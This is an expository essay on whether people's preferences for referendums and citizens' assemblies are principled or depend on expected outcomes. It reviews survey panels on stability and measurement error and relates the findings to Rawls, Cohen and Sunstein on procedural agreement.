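In 2016, for *Preferences for direct democracy*, Harms and Landwehr (2017) randomly assigned about 2,900 Germans to one of four subjects: assisted suicide, immigration, taxation or renewable energy. Each person chose whether the subject should be decided by a referendum, parliament, a binding recommendation from independent experts, or negotiation between representatives of the groups affected. Respondents then gave their own opinion on the subject and estimated the majority's. They had stated how much they wanted referendums in general in a survey the year before, so the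 subject they were later assigned could not have influenced that answer.

People who expected a clear majority on their side were about 25 percentage points more likely to choose a referendum than people who expected a clear majority against them. General attitudes mattered more. People who most strongly favored holding more referendums in Germany were about 48 points more likely to choose one than people who favored it least. A general preference is therefore a fairly good guide to what someone will want in a particular case, even if the expected result can change their choice.

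Harms and Landwehr then looked at likely winners and likely losers separately. They found no evidence that people avoided referendums because they expected to lose. If anything, people were more likely to choose a referendum when they expected the public to have a clear view, even one they disagreed with. Harms and Landwehr call this majoritarianism. It is an intrinsic reason to support a referendum, because people who hold it think a clear majority should get its way whether or not they belong to it.

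The evidence for majoritarianism is weak, though. It disappeared in separate analyses of each topic that took age, education and other characteristics into account. Depending on the topic, only about 1% to 6% of respondents expected a clear majority against them, which is too few to show much about how likely losers behave. On immigration, where likely losers did turn away from referendums, the result is based on perhaps a dozen people.

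Expecting to win made people more likely to choose a referendum on assisted suicide and immigration, but not on taxation or renewable energy. On immigration, among people who expected a clear majority on their side, opponents of admitting refugees were 56 points more likely to choose a referendum than supporters were. Yet most people in the survey did not share these opponents' view. This is the false consensus that Theiss-Morse described, and here it led people to ask for a vote they would probably have lost.

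Both groups expected to win, so that expectation can't explain why only one of them wanted a vote. Harms and Landwehr suggest that the opponents believed in a silent majority of ordinary Germans. Another possible explanation is Werner's point about the status quo. Germany had recently admitted many refugees, so people who approved didn't need a referendum to get their way. They may also have thought it wrong to let a majority vote on whether to shelter people in danger, in which case they were acting on principle.

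Werner warns that people who demand a referendum because they are sure of winning may lose, and then think less of the political system than if there had been no vote. Referendums in other countries can have a similar effect, as the German reaction to the Brexit vote suggests.

### What parties, experts and the public recommend

When someone proposes a referendum, most people don't have a poll to consult, but they may know which party wants it. In *Cue-taking, populist attitudes, and support for holding a referendum*, Fölsch, Dolezal and colleagues (2024) tested how much such cues affect support for holding one. In May 2022, they asked roughly 1,100 people in Austria and a similar number in Germany to imagine that their country decided major issues by referendum, as Switzerland does. Each person saw ten pairs of possible referendums and chose which one in each pair should be held. The researchers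 randomly varied the policy and whether the public, independent experts and a named political party supported holding the vote.

Respondents were about 7.5 to 12.5 points more likely to choose a referendum if they agreed with the policy, and less likely by a similar amount if they disagreed. A demand for the referendum from a party they liked added about 6 points, while support from experts and support from the public each added only about 2.5 points.

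The effect of the policy may be partly an artifact of the forced choice. Someone who has to pick between a referendum on cutting the carbon tax and one on making immigration easier may pick the policy he prefers, and he can't say that parliament should decide both. Fölsch and colleagues also had people rate each referendum from 0 to 10 and got much the same results. This weakens the objection, though people could have rated the policies instead of the referendums there too.

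The small effect of public support does not contradict the Dutch and German surveys, because respondents learned whether most people wanted a referendum, not whether most people wanted the policy. Dennis could read that 70% of the town wants a vote on the car ban and still not know which side would win.

The effect of a favored party is also hard to classify. People may infer that their party expects to win, or they may trust its judgment without thinking about the result. In the second case, their support depends on who is asking for the referendum, but it isn't quite instrumental. Fölsch and colleagues also predicted that opposition from a party people didn't favor would make them more likely to want a referendum, but it made them less likely to want one, so they weren't just doing the reverse of what the other side recommended.

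People who supported direct democracy in general responded to the policy and the cues in much the same way as people who opposed it. The same was true of people with and without populist attitudes. The researchers had expected populists to care more about what the public wanted and less about what experts wanted, but found no systematic difference. They conclude that populists, like everyone else, support referendums mainly as a way to get the results they want.

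That conclusion concerns why people want a referendum, not how they respond to losing one. Werner and Jacobs (2021) studied both in *Are Populists Sore Losers?*. Fölsch and colleagues report that the study found populist citizens more likely to accept a referendum's result even when it went against them. Dennis may ask for a referendum because he expects to win, and still think the town should abide by the result if he loses. He would then demand the procedure for instrumental reasons but accept it for at least partly intrinsic ones.

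### Matching the procedure to the subject

People who want a referendum on one subject but not on another may simply think that only some questions suit a public vote. That could explain why the Spaniards in Wojcieszak's 2014 study were keener to let citizens decide on abortion than on taxation. She treated abortion as an easy issue, which people can judge by their values, and taxation as a hard one, which requires technical knowledge.

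Harms and Landwehr found a similar pattern in Germany. Among people with the same general attitude to referendums, those asked about assisted suicide were about 11 points more likely to choose a referendum than those asked about renewable energy, and those asked about immigration were about 9 points more likely. The difference between taxation and energy was not significant. Respondents were assigned subjects at random, so these gaps reflect the subjects rather than differences between the people asked about them.

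However, Wojcieszak also found that people with extreme views on abortion and immigration were more likely to want citizens to help decide those issues. Fölsch and colleagues suggest that people with extreme views have more to gain from bypassing their representatives because their views tend to be further from current policy. They may also just care more about the issue and want to be involved. Her results therefore give some support to each side.

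People may also see referendums as a remedy for a particular fault in government. Werner, Marien and Felicetti (2020) examined this in *A problem-based approach to understanding public support for referendums*, using answers from about 37,000 people in 29 European countries. Respondents who thought governments should change their plans in response to what most people think were keener on referendums if they felt their own government didn't do so. Those who thought governments should stick to their plans were less keen on referendums if they felt their government failed to. Dissatisfaction with how the courts treat people, or with efforts to fight poverty, made no detectable difference. These results suggest that people have some idea of which problems referendums can fix.

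People who were completely dissatisfied with how well the government listens supported referendums only about 0.7 points more, on a scale from 0 to 10, than people who were completely satisfied. The link was weaker in countries that had held more referendums. Werner and colleagues suggest this may be because people who say the government doesn't listen mean that it doesn't listen to them. Experience with referendums would then teach them that the public doesn't always agree with them either. If so, their apparent view about how government should work is partly a complaint about results.

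### An experiment that could separate the two

To separate instrumental support from a principled match between procedure and subject, researchers would have to keep the subject the same and vary the expected result. They could ask one random group of residents in a town like Dennis's to imagine that a poll found a clear majority for the car ban, another to imagine a clear majority against it, and a third to imagine an even split. Whatever the poll found, people who think traffic is a good subject for a referendum should want one, and those who think it too complicated should not. Instrumental supporters should want one mainly when the majority is on their side, and majoritarians should want one whenever there is a clear majority.

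None of the surveys did quite this. Harms and Landwehr randomly varied the subject but only asked people what they expected the majority to think. Fölsch and colleagues varied whether the public wanted a referendum, but not whether it wanted the policy.

Researchers could also reverse the proposal by asking some people about a referendum to raise taxes on high incomes and others about one to cut them. If taxation is too complicated for a public vote, that objection applies to both referendums. Werner lists the lack of reversed proposals among the limits of her study.

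Randomly assigning people to groups would show the average effect on each side, but not exactly how many people have conditional views. In the town of 100 voters, support in the experiment would be 90% among likely winners and 50% among likely losers. Between 40 and 50 people would therefore support a referendum either way, the same range as before. To narrow it down, researchers would have to ask the same people about both situations, preferably some weeks apart so that respondents don't just repeat their earlier answer to seem consistent.

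Even then, some answers would be hard to classify. A person who believes that majorities should not vote on a minority's rights ought to object to such a referendum whether the minority would win or lose. If he objects only when the minority would lose, his opposition depends on the result, though he may have nothing to gain from it himself.

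## Whether views about procedure last

Suppose a pollster asks Dennis in March whether a citizens' assembly should decide on a car ban, and he says yes. A year later she asks him again, and he says no. He may have changed his mind, but he may also have taken "decide" to mean "advise" the first time, or been unsure both times and happened to give different answers. His two answers aren't enough to tell which happened. To find out whether preferences about process last, researchers first have to separate changes of mind from measurement error.

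### Telling a changed mind from a noisy question

Converse took unstable answers as a sign that many people had no opinion. In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, Achen (1975) reanalyzed Converse's data with a model that allows for vagueness in the questions and answer categories, and attributed nearly all the inconsistency to that vagueness. He also pointed out that Converse had to revise the questions before putting them to members of Congress, because the simple wording made them hard to answer.

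Researchers need to question the same people at least three times to separate noise from real changes of view. In the simplest version of the method, which the sociologist David Heise published in 1969, they compare the correlations between the three waves. Noise lowers all the correlations by the same proportion, however much time passes between interviews. Real changes add up over time, so they lower the correlation between the first and third waves the most.

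Let *q* be the reliability of the question, which is the share of the variation in answers that comes from real differences between people's views. Let *s*₁₂ be the correlation between people's underlying views in waves 1 and 2, and *s*₂₃ the same for waves 2 and 3. The correlations between their answers are then:

*r*₁₂ = *q* × *s*₁₂

*r*₂₃ = *q* × *s*₂₃

*r*₁₃ = *q* × *s*₁₂ × *s*₂₃

Multiplying the first two correlations and dividing by the third gives the reliability, *q*. If the correlations are 0.60 between waves 1 and 2, 0.60 between waves 2 and 3, and 0.54 between waves 1 and 3, *q* is 0.60 × 0.60 / 0.54, or 0.67. The stability of the underlying view from wave 1 to wave 3 is 0.54 / 0.67, or 0.81. A researcher who looked only at the 0.54 would greatly underestimate how stable people's views are.

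The table shows how much depends on the correlation between the first and third waves.

| Waves 1 and 2 | Waves 2 and 3 | Waves 1 and 3 | Reliability | Stability from wave 1 to wave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.36 |

A researcher who stopped after two waves would see 0.60 both in the top row, where nobody's view really changes, and in the bottom row, where the answers contain no noise.

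The calculation assumes that the question is equally reliable in every wave, which may be false if people learn what the question means from a public debate. It also assumes that errors in one wave are unrelated to errors in the next. People who remember their last answer, or who agree with every statement, repeat the same error, and the method counts it as a lasting view. Finally, it assumes that people don't return to old views. If Dennis turns against assemblies for a few months after a bad one and then changes back, the method will count his temporary change as noise.

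Errors should also be unrelated to people's true views, but Achen concedes that this fails at the ends of a scale, because someone who strongly agrees can only err downward. He tested whether this mattered by merging the answers into three categories, which should have made the problem worse, and got almost the same results.

A more basic difficulty is that Converse and Achen can both explain the same correlations. Converse had found that answers in the first interview predicted those in the third as well as answers in the second did, as in the top row. Under the method, this pattern implies perfect stability. But suppose that three people in ten have fixed opinions, evenly divided between the two sides, and the rest flip a coin. The correlation between any two waves is then 0.30, and the method gives a reliability of 0.30 and a stability of 1.00, even though most of these people have no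 opinion.

One way to decide between the two accounts is to see whose answers are noisy. If vague questions are to blame, they should confuse almost everyone, which fits Achen's finding that groups of people differed only slightly. However, *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement* (1991) reports that older people and people with less schooling gave the least reliable answers. Vague questions probably make everyone's answers noisier, but some people's more than others'. Respondents may also be ambivalent, as Zaller and Feldman suggest, and their mix of reasons can be perfectly stable while their answers look very noisy.

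### German pro-Europeans after the Brexit vote

Random errors mostly cancel out in the average of a large group, so noise is unlikely to explain why one group's average moves in one direction after an event and stays there. Steiner and Landwehr found such a movement in *Learning the Brexit lesson?*, which used a panel of 2,725 German voters who answered online surveys between June 2013 and March 2018. In seven of the eighteen waves, respondents said how far they agreed that citizens should be able to initiate binding federal referendums. Germany has had no national referendum since the Weimar Republic, but politicians had debated the idea for years, so many respondents had probably thought about it.

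Average support for such referendums stayed between about 2.8 and 3.0 on a scale from 0 to 4 throughout the period, with little change after Britain voted to leave the European Union in June 2016. But Steiner and Landwehr also grouped respondents by their views on European integration in September 2013. Among those who had wanted more integration, average support for referendums fell from 2.75 in October 2015 to 2.41 in October 2016. It had not been falling before, and it had not recovered by September 2017. Support barely changed among those who had wanted less integration. The gap between the two groups grew from 0.33 points in July 2013 to 0.93 in September 2017.

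Pro-Europeans' average support for referendums fell by 0.34 points, less than a tenth of the scale, to 2.41, which is still on the favorable side of the midpoint. It fell more among the strongest supporters of integration, by about 0.7 points.

The pattern was also clearest among well-informed people, those who had answered at least eight of nine factual questions about politics correctly. In this group, the more someone favored integration, the more their support for referendums fell. Among the less informed, only the strongest supporters of integration became markedly less keen on referendums. Converse associated unstable answers with people who knew and cared little about a subject, but here people had to follow the news to have a reason to change their minds.

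Steiner and Landwehr think that pro-Europeans learned that a referendum can go against them. Another possibility is that informed people noticed faults in the British campaign, such as false claims, and came to doubt referendums on principle. In that case, informed opponents of integration should have had doubts too, but they didn't. (They may have read different newspapers, or found it easier to overlook faults in a vote that their side won.)

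Changes in party positions don't explain much of the fall either, because the result was similar when Steiner and Landwehr compared people who intended to vote for the same party. Germany's own debate over refugees is harder to rule out as a cause. People who favored immigration also became less supportive of referendums, and immigration was a leading issue in the British campaign. Views on Europe still had an effect after Steiner and Landwehr took views on immigration into account. Under either explanation, people's support for referendums followed the results they expected.

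Anyone who studied these respondents only between 2013 and 2015 would have thought their views were settled. Their support for referendums partly depended on their belief that most voters agreed with them about Europe, and that belief seems to have lasted until 2016.

The same data show roughly how steady individual answers were. Among people with the same view of Europe, those who were one point apart on referendums in 2015 were on average about 0.65 points apart a year later. Some of this narrowing is noise, since someone who ticked a more favorable box than he meant to will tend to give a less favorable answer next time. If answers were about as spread out in both years, the correlation between them was also about 0.65. Views on European integration correlated at 0.60 over a gap three times as long. This suggests that views about referendums were less settled than views about Europe, or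 that the referendum question was noisier.

### Winning and losing a referendum

The Germans in that panel had watched a foreign vote, whereas Brummel (2020), in *'You Can't Always Get What You Want'*, studied people whose own side had won or lost, using surveys from before and after five referendums in Bavaria, Finland and the Netherlands. Support for referendums fell among the losers in nearly all cases, but there was very little evidence that it rose among the winners. Steiner and Landwehr's main results show the same pattern, although in a second analysis using all seven waves, support rose by about 0.1 points among the strongest opponents of integration.

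Harms and Landwehr, by contrast, had no evidence that people avoided referendums they merely expected to lose. Perhaps people don't take the possibility of losing seriously until they have lost.

Winners' views may change less than losers' because many winners already supported referendums strongly before the vote, so their answers had little room to rise. This explanation is simpler than another possibility, that most people assume others agree with them and so are surprised only when they lose. In that case, unexpected results should cause the largest changes, but *Euphoria and hangovers in direct democracy*, a Utrecht University thesis on four referendums in the same three places, reports that an unexpected result barely increased the effect.

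The thesis also reports that support stayed high or fairly high afterward, even among losers. Losing seems to weaken support for referendums more often than it ends it. Those who keep supporting referendums may do so on principle, or because they hope to win the next one.

If losing a referendum makes people less supportive of referendums and winning doesn't make them more supportive, support might slowly fall in a country that holds several contentious ones. Support did fall between 2012 and 2017 in Switzerland, the Netherlands, Britain and Hungary, all of which held a contested vote in that period. The fall was especially large in the Netherlands, where the government had openly questioned the merits of direct democracy. But the two surveys sampled different people, so they can't show whether the losers were the ones who changed their minds.

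People can also lose a referendum without losing support for the wider political system. *The Winner Takes It All* reports surveys of 1,049 people in two similar Belgian neighborhoods, taken before and after a local referendum that only one of them held. Support for the political system and those who run it rose among the winners and did not fall significantly among the losers. This is the reverse of the pattern for referendum support. Dennis could lose a vote on the car ban and decide that referendums are a bad idea, but think no worse of the council that called one.

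The second neighborhood makes this study more convincing than a simple before-and-after survey, because it shows how much answers change when nobody has voted on anything. In *Can Direct Democracy Save Democracy?*, Marien makes the same comparison for process preferences, using a three-wave panel of 1,113 Belgians. Few had experienced a referendum before, so most could not have learned from past votes as Swiss citizens might.

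Losers may also judge the conduct of a referendum more harshly. Researchers who followed more than 13,000 people in Britain found that winners and losers came to disagree sharply about whether the Brexit referendum had been fair. The gap was far larger than after any general election on record, and it grew as time passed. Someone can firmly believe that votes should be fair and still let the result decide whether he thinks a particular vote was fair.

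### Lasting distrust and passing disappointment

In a Dutch online panel, 1,180 people answered questions about several political procedures after the 2017 parliamentary election, and many of them answered again in 2019 and 2020. Lasting differences between people accounted for about 70% of the variation in answers to two statements about referendums. The figure was about 60% for having voters elect the prime minister directly, 48% for having a strong leader who bends the rules to get things done, and 43% for letting an elected parliament make the decisions.

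These percentages can be read as the average correlation between any two waves, so 70% means that support for referendums was fairly steady over three years. The remaining 30% is a mixture of noise and real change. Some of the 70% may reflect a lasting tendency to agree with statements, because agreeing always counted as support for referendums.

Support for a rule-bending leader was much less steady. Bloeser and colleagues linked it to the stealth items, but they questioned each American only once. If Americans resemble the Dutch in this, many of those who wanted such a leader in November 2018 would have answered differently a year or two later. The low figure for parliament needs a different interpretation. If nearly everyone thinks parliament should decide, their views differ little in any lasting way, and small changes in their answers make up a large share of the variation.

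Support for the two statements about referendums also moved in opposite directions after 2017. Average support for holding referendums on some important decisions fell, while support for making as many decisions as possible by referendum rose. This makes it hard to say whether the Dutch wanted more or fewer referendums in 2020 than in 2017. A pollster who had used only one of the statements would have had a clear answer, but that answer would have depended on which statement she used.

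The researchers mainly asked whether people turn to other procedures when they lose trust in politicians. People whose trust in parliament, government and parties was one point lower on average supported referendums about a quarter of a point more. But when an individual's trust fell by one point, their support for referendums rose by only 0.04 points. Process preferences therefore seem to be linked much more to long-standing distrust than to recent disappointment. This fits Hibbing and Theiss-Morse's view that people want referendums as a check on politicians they have never trusted.

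Measurement error probably exaggerates the contrast. A person's average trust over three waves is fairly reliable, but the difference between one wave and that average contains a lot of error, which makes the effect of a real loss of trust look smaller than it is. Trust had also risen in June 2020 because of the pandemic, and three years may be too short for disappointment to change what people want from a political system. The survey also cannot rule out that people first decided they wanted referendums and then lost trust in politicians who refused to hold them.

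### Populist attitudes as a comparison

Populist attitudes are broader than process preferences, but they include the belief that the people should be sovereign. *Neither a Trait nor Wildly Fluctuating* (Schimpf, Wuttke and Schoen, 2023) tracked populist attitudes in 5,333 Germans over six waves between August 2017 and March 2021. It scored each person on belief in popular sovereignty, hostility to elites and belief that the people are all alike. It then used the lowest of the three scores, because someone who rejects any one of these ideas is not a populist.

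Scores for populist attitudes in the first wave correlated at 0.71 with scores about six weeks later and at 0.59 with scores three and a half years later. Schimpf and colleagues therefore describe 59% of the variation as lasting, 12% as changing slowly and 29% as highly unstable. Achen would probably suspect that much of the 29% was measurement error. If hardly anyone's views changed in the first six weeks, 0.71 is roughly the reliability of the scale, and the stability of the underlying attitude over the whole period is 0.59 / 0.71, or 0.83. Populist attitudes would then be quite durable. However, a German federal election fell within the first six weeks, so some people may have changed their minds during that time.

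Individuals' views look less stable. Schimpf and colleagues sorted people in each wave into those who agreed with populist ideas, those who disagreed, and those in between, and found that 67% changed category at least once. Over six waves, though, small errors can produce many such changes. Someone whose view never changes, but who has a 15% chance of being put in the wrong category each time, has about a 62% chance of changing category at least once (1 − 0.85⁶). A statistical test suggested that random error could not explain all the changes, because some groups of respondents changed more than others.

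The comparison with other attitudes is more useful, because the same people answered in the same survey. On belief in the people's sovereignty, the part closest to a process preference, 61% changed category at least once, compared with 39% on how interested they were in politics and 85% on how the economy was doing. The panel's members were more involved in politics than most Germans, so the rest of the population may be less steady in their views.

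Stability also mattered for how people voted. Of those who agreed with populist ideas in every wave, 54% said they had voted in the 2017 election for the Alternative for Germany, a party that political scientists commonly call populist, compared with 31% of those who agreed before the election but not in every wave. But only about 1% of the sample agreed in all six waves, so the 54% is a share of roughly 50 people. If process preferences work the same way, a poll will overstate how many people would act on them, because it counts those who happen to agree that week together with those who always agree.

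### Does discussion change people's minds?

A survey respondent may have a few seconds to choose between forms of government. Goldberg, Wyss and Bächtiger (2019), in *Deliberating or Thinking (Twice) About Democratic Preferences*, suspected that such answers were often poorly formed and would change if people had time to think. In 2016, they presented 256 Germans with four models of government: decisions by representatives, direct democracy, a dialogue among citizens, and an integrated model that combines all three. They applied the models to decisions about building a home for asylum seekers and about speed limits to reduce air pollution.

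The three researchers assigned participants at random to three groups. The first read arguments for and against each model and then discussed them in an online forum. The second read the arguments without discussing them. The third only read descriptions of the models and answered the questions twice. Discussion did not change people's preferences or improve their knowledge any more than reading the arguments or answering twice did. *What German citizens want from democracy* (2019) adds that there was no effect even among people who had posted comments.

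One reason, they think, is that people's views were already consistent. Before the experiment, those who valued participation tended to favor the models that offer more of it, while those who valued efficiency and delegation preferred to leave decisions to representatives. This is evidence that most people don't make up their process preferences on the spot, but it is not very strong, since someone who has just said he values participation doesn't have to think hard to prefer a participatory model. Consistency on one day also doesn't show that people will hold the same views next year.

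The experiment was also small. If the three groups were about equal in size, each had around 85 people, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect.

Participants who were unhappy with current politics preferred each of the three alternatives over government by representatives alone, but didn't clearly favor any one of them. They firmly believed that citizens should have more say but had hardly any view about how. A town council that wanted to please them could not tell from their answers whether to hold a referendum or set up a citizens' assembly.

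Larger events in the United States have moved opinion more. In a deliberative poll, a representative sample of people answers a questionnaire, discusses the issues using briefing materials, and answers again. In 2023, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab and its partners held one in which nearly 600 Americans considered 76 proposals for reforming democracy, on subjects such as access to voting and the Supreme Court. *New National Deliberative Poll Shows Bipartisan Support for Polarizing Issues*, the lab's own summary, reports many significant changes toward agreement between the parties. When the organizers questioned more than 500 of the participants again about three months later, many of the changes in their views on voting and elections had lasted.

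A similar event took place in Philadelphia in June 2025. Votebeat (2025), a news site that covers elections, reports that fewer than half of the Democrats there initially supported requiring voters to show a government photo ID obtained with proof of citizenship. After the discussions, 57% did. This shift is striking because Republicans usually favor such rules and most American politicians treat voter ID as a fight over which party gains votes. The Democrats may have become less concerned with who would benefit, or decided that the rule would hurt their party less than they had feared.

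The American and German results may not conflict. The control group in the 2023 event only filled in questionnaires, so the organizers could show that the event as a whole changed people's views, but not whether the discussion or the briefing materials caused the change. Goldberg and colleagues compared discussion with reading and found that discussion added nothing. The Germans also judged broad models of government, which follow fairly directly from a person's values, while the Americans judged specific rules they may have known little about. A person who is certain that elections should be fair can still learn over a weekend how officials check a voter's identity.

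If Dennis changes his mind about assemblies after hearing good arguments and holds the new view for years, his first answer was a poor guide to his considered view, but his second may be a good one. Three months is a short time to judge whether a new view lasts, and the participants may have remembered what they said at the end of the event and wanted to seem consistent.

### How rarely researchers ask again

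Few studies have asked the same people the same question about procedure three or more times. The surveys that introduced the stealth and sunshine items asked each respondent about them once. Werner writes that process preferences are less stable than scholars had assumed, by which she means that the same person wants a referendum on one proposal but not on another. She could observe this in a single survey.

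Most existing panels cover referendums, because a referendum has a date and a result, so researchers know when to ask again. Faas and Bowler's *Citizen Attitudes towards Referendum Processes* describes a panel that began before a vote on moving Stuttgart's main train station underground and continued for up to three years afterward, long enough to see whether losers who turn against a referendum later change their minds.

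Citizens' assemblies and expert panels have received much less of this attention, although people know less about them and probably give noisier answers when asked about them. In Dennis's town, a pollster could ask the same residents three times, some months apart, whether the council, an assembly or a referendum should settle the car ban. The correlations between the three rounds of answers would let her estimate how much of the switching was noise. She should also ask each time what people expect each body to decide, because a stable answer may only reflect a stable expectation.

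## What shallow agreement on a procedure can justify

Many political theorists hope that people who disagree deeply about values can at least agree on how to decide. Their argument has four steps:

1. People disagree about values.
2. They agree more about which procedures are fair.
3. If people agree on a procedure, those who lose have a reason to accept its result.
4. A society should therefore settle disputes about values by a procedure that its members agree on.

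The British philosopher Stuart Hampshire held a view of this kind, writing that "outcomes are by their nature open to dispute, but processes need not be" (quoted in Cohen 1994, *Pluralism and Proceduralism*). On this view, people can reasonably insist on being heard but not on winning.

Thin process preferences weaken different steps of the argument, depending on how they are thin. If many people had only a weak preference, or none, before a pollster asked, there is less agreement on procedures than step 2 claims. Support that depends on the expected result threatens step 3, because the losers are the ones who need a reason to accept the result, and they may have backed the procedure only because they expected to win. In the imagined town where 70 of 100 voters back a referendum whichever side is ahead, half of the likely losers don't back it.

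Inconsistent preferences make the conclusion useless as advice. If the same majority wants both the council and a citizens' assembly to have the last word, the town still has to choose between them. When preferences are unstable, people who agree to a procedure may not accept its result months later. If Dennis backs an assembly in March but has turned against assemblies by the time it reports, reminding him of his earlier answer probably won't persuade him to accept what it recommends.

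### Are views about values any firmer?

Step 2 is a comparison, so the same tests should apply to views about values. Suppose 70% of people have real opinions and the other 30% answer at random. If everyone with a real opinion backs a procedure, a poll will find 85% support, which understates the agreement. If real opinions on a policy are evenly divided, the poll will find an even split, and we can't see from the total that 30% of the answers are random. Acquiescence bias, on the other hand, inflates support for procedures, because statements about fair procedures invite agreement. We therefore can't tell which views are thinner from a poll that finds 85% support for a procedure and 50% for a policy.

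The comparison is also unfair if it sets an abstract principle against a particular case. Nearly everyone thinks decisions should be fair, but nearly everyone also thinks children should be safe and sick people should get treatment. People disagree about both the car ban and whether an assembly should decide on it. Prothro and Grigg found that agreement on democratic principles shrank once they asked about particular cases, and agreement on values probably shrinks in the same way. It would be fairer to compare principles with principles and cases with cases, and it is not obvious that people would then agree more on procedures.

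If views about values are thin too, people disagree less deeply than step 1 suggests, and the need for an agreed procedure is less urgent. Whether a loser accepts a result depends on how much he cares about the procedure compared with what he has lost. A faint preference for letting the council decide may be enough to settle the color of the bus shelters, but it will do little to reconcile someone to a decision that he thinks legalizes murder. The argument is therefore weakest in the disputes people care most about, which are the ones its defenders most want to settle.

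Cohen instead objects that people can't agree on a procedure without also agreeing on some values. He imagines a country whose citizens all accept democratic procedures but don't agree on religious freedom. A majority then passes a constitutional amendment requiring everyone to worship on Sunday. Everyone can still vote and speak freely, so opponents can campaign for repeal. But Cohen asks how people who believe God requires them to worship on another day could have consented to a process that might impose this on them. They would be more likely to agree to a constitution that gave the majority no power over worship.

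A defender of purely procedural agreement could propose a different procedure, such as requiring a very large majority for laws about religion. Cohen replies that anyone who calls this procedure fairer because it protects worship has already agreed that worship deserves protection.

Cohen concedes that as moral disagreement grows, people will agree on less, but he doesn't see why they would stop agreeing on values and still agree on procedures. He compares this to mathematicians who disagree about what counts as a proof. They may accept fewer theorems, but they won't be left with theorems about even numbers and none about odd ones. The analogy shows at most that moral disagreement can reduce agreement on procedures too. It doesn't show how much people agree on either, and Cohen says his conclusion holds only if people can agree on procedures. He also accepts that people often tolerate a result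 they find objectionable because they had a fair chance to make their case.

### Four things a council could claim

Suppose a poll in Dennis's town finds that 70% of residents want a citizens' assembly to decide on the car ban. How firm their preferences must be depends on what the council wants to use the poll for.

The council could claim that residents have authorized the assembly, much as a patient authorizes an operation by signing a consent form. To authorize it, residents must understand what an assembly is and know that it may decide against them, so an answer from someone who has just heard of assemblies isn't enough. They also can't authorize two bodies to have the last word on the same question. But their support doesn't have to be lasting or high-minded, since someone who signs a contract for profit and regrets it a week later is still bound by it.

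Even if all 70% had firm views, the poll would be a poor form of authorization. People who answer a pollster don't think they are committing themselves to anything, and they can't consent on behalf of the other 30%.

A more modest claim is that residents would accept an assembly if they thought it over. This allows their present answers to be weak or inconsistent, as long as they are a good guide to what people would conclude. A poll alone can't establish that. The council would have to teach a sample of residents about assemblies, show them where their answers conflict, ask them to imagine losing, and find out what they still accept. Their considered view may be quite different from their first answers, as it was for the Democrats in Philadelphia who came to support stricter voter ID.

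If the council only wants to predict whether people will obey the decision, it doesn't matter whether they obey out of habit, self-interest or principle. Yıldız, in *Rawls' Conceptions of Constitutional Consensus and Overlapping Consensus*, quotes a distinction by the political scientists Juan Linz and Alfred Stepan. A democracy is secure in people's behavior when no important group spends significant resources on replacing it or breaking away. It is secure in their attitudes when a strong majority believes, even during a crisis, that democratic procedures are the best way to govern. The Tallahassee mayoral campaign suggests that the first kind of security can exist without the second. To predict compliance, the council needs to know what the losers will do after they lose, and a poll taken beforehand is only a rough guide.

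Finally, the council could expect that nobody will protest, which doesn't require residents to have any preference. They may keep quiet because they approve, because they haven't heard about the assembly, or because complaining would take up an evening. Their silence makes the town easier to run, but the council can easily mistake it for evidence that they chose the procedure.

### Rawls on agreement that starts shallow

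The philosopher John Rawls thought that people could begin with a shallow agreement and become more committed to it over time. The shallowest kind he describes is a modus vivendi, which each side accepts only because it suits its interests for now. His example in *Justice as Fairness* (2001) is sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants, who both believed that rulers should suppress heresy. They accepted toleration reluctantly because the alternative was endless civil war, and either side would have dropped it after becoming dominant.

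In what Rawls calls an overlapping consensus, people with different religions and philosophies support the same political principles, each for their own moral reasons, and continue to support them if their own group becomes dominant. Whether support survives a shift in power therefore distinguishes an overlapping consensus from a modus vivendi. An experiment that varied which side people expected to win a referendum would test this on a small scale.

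Rawls places a constitutional consensus between the two. As Cohen explains, this is an agreement on democratic procedures and the rights they require, such as voting and political speech. It is narrow because it leaves out matters such as fair distribution and freedom of conscience. It is also shallow, because people can accept the rules without agreeing on what makes them fair or on what it means to treat citizens as equals.

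Rawls thinks such an agreement can deepen because most people have never worked out how their political principles fit with the rest of their beliefs. A believer may support toleration without having asked whether her religion requires, permits or forbids it. As she sees that toleration works and that other people keep to it, she comes to trust them and to value toleration for itself. If she later discovers a conflict with her religion, she may adjust her religious views instead of giving up toleration. Rawls therefore sees an advantage in the loose, unexamined beliefs that trouble survey researchers.

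Cohen adds that political competition can push in the same direction. Early in the twentieth century, European socialist parties presented themselves as the agents of industrial workers, whom they expected to become the majority. Workers did not become the majority, so the parties had to appeal to other voters too in order to win elections. They began to speak about the welfare of all citizens, which reinforced the idea that every citizen counts equally.

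Someone who discovers a conflict between a procedure and her other beliefs may give up the procedure. German pro-Europeans, for example, became less keen on referendums after the Brexit vote. Rawls calls his account a conjecture and claims only to show that agreement can deepen, which is too little to justify relying on it to deepen in a particular country. Klosko, in *Rawls's Public Reason and American Society*, objects that Rawls gives no evidence that citizens share the ideas he starts from, such as society as a fair system of cooperation. Rawls seems to think that people hold these ideas implicitly and would recognize them if someone spelled them out. Klosko doubts that they would agree on what the ideas mean.

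Rawls may also have been too pessimistic about agreements based on self-interest. Basu (2021), in *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational*, argues that a democratic modus vivendi can remain stable even when power shifts. She draws on formal models in which people keep to democratic rules because doing so is in their interest.

Suppose a party has just lost an election, values holding office at 10, and has a 40% chance of winning next time. Waiting is then worth 4. If it tried to seize power now, it would succeed half the time and lose 3 either way, so rebelling is worth 0.5 × 10 − 3, or 2. The party therefore accepts defeat, and would do so even if it lost support, as long as its chance of winning next time stayed above 20%. A permanent minority has no such reason to wait. Still, if Basu is right, instrumental support may be enough to predict compliance, even though losers can't infer from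 it whether the result was fair.

### Sunstein on agreement without shared reasons

Legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks that agreements can be useful because they are shallow. He calls them incompletely theorized because they leave out some of the reasons or details. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), Sunstein describes how people who can't agree on an abstract principle can still agree on something more specific. For example, Dennis may want a referendum on the car ban because he thinks the people should rule, while his neighbor wants one because she is sick of hearing about the ban. They can hold the referendum without settling who has the better reason. Sunstein thinks such agreements make society more stable and let people show each other respect, since neither side has to defeat the other's deepest beliefs.

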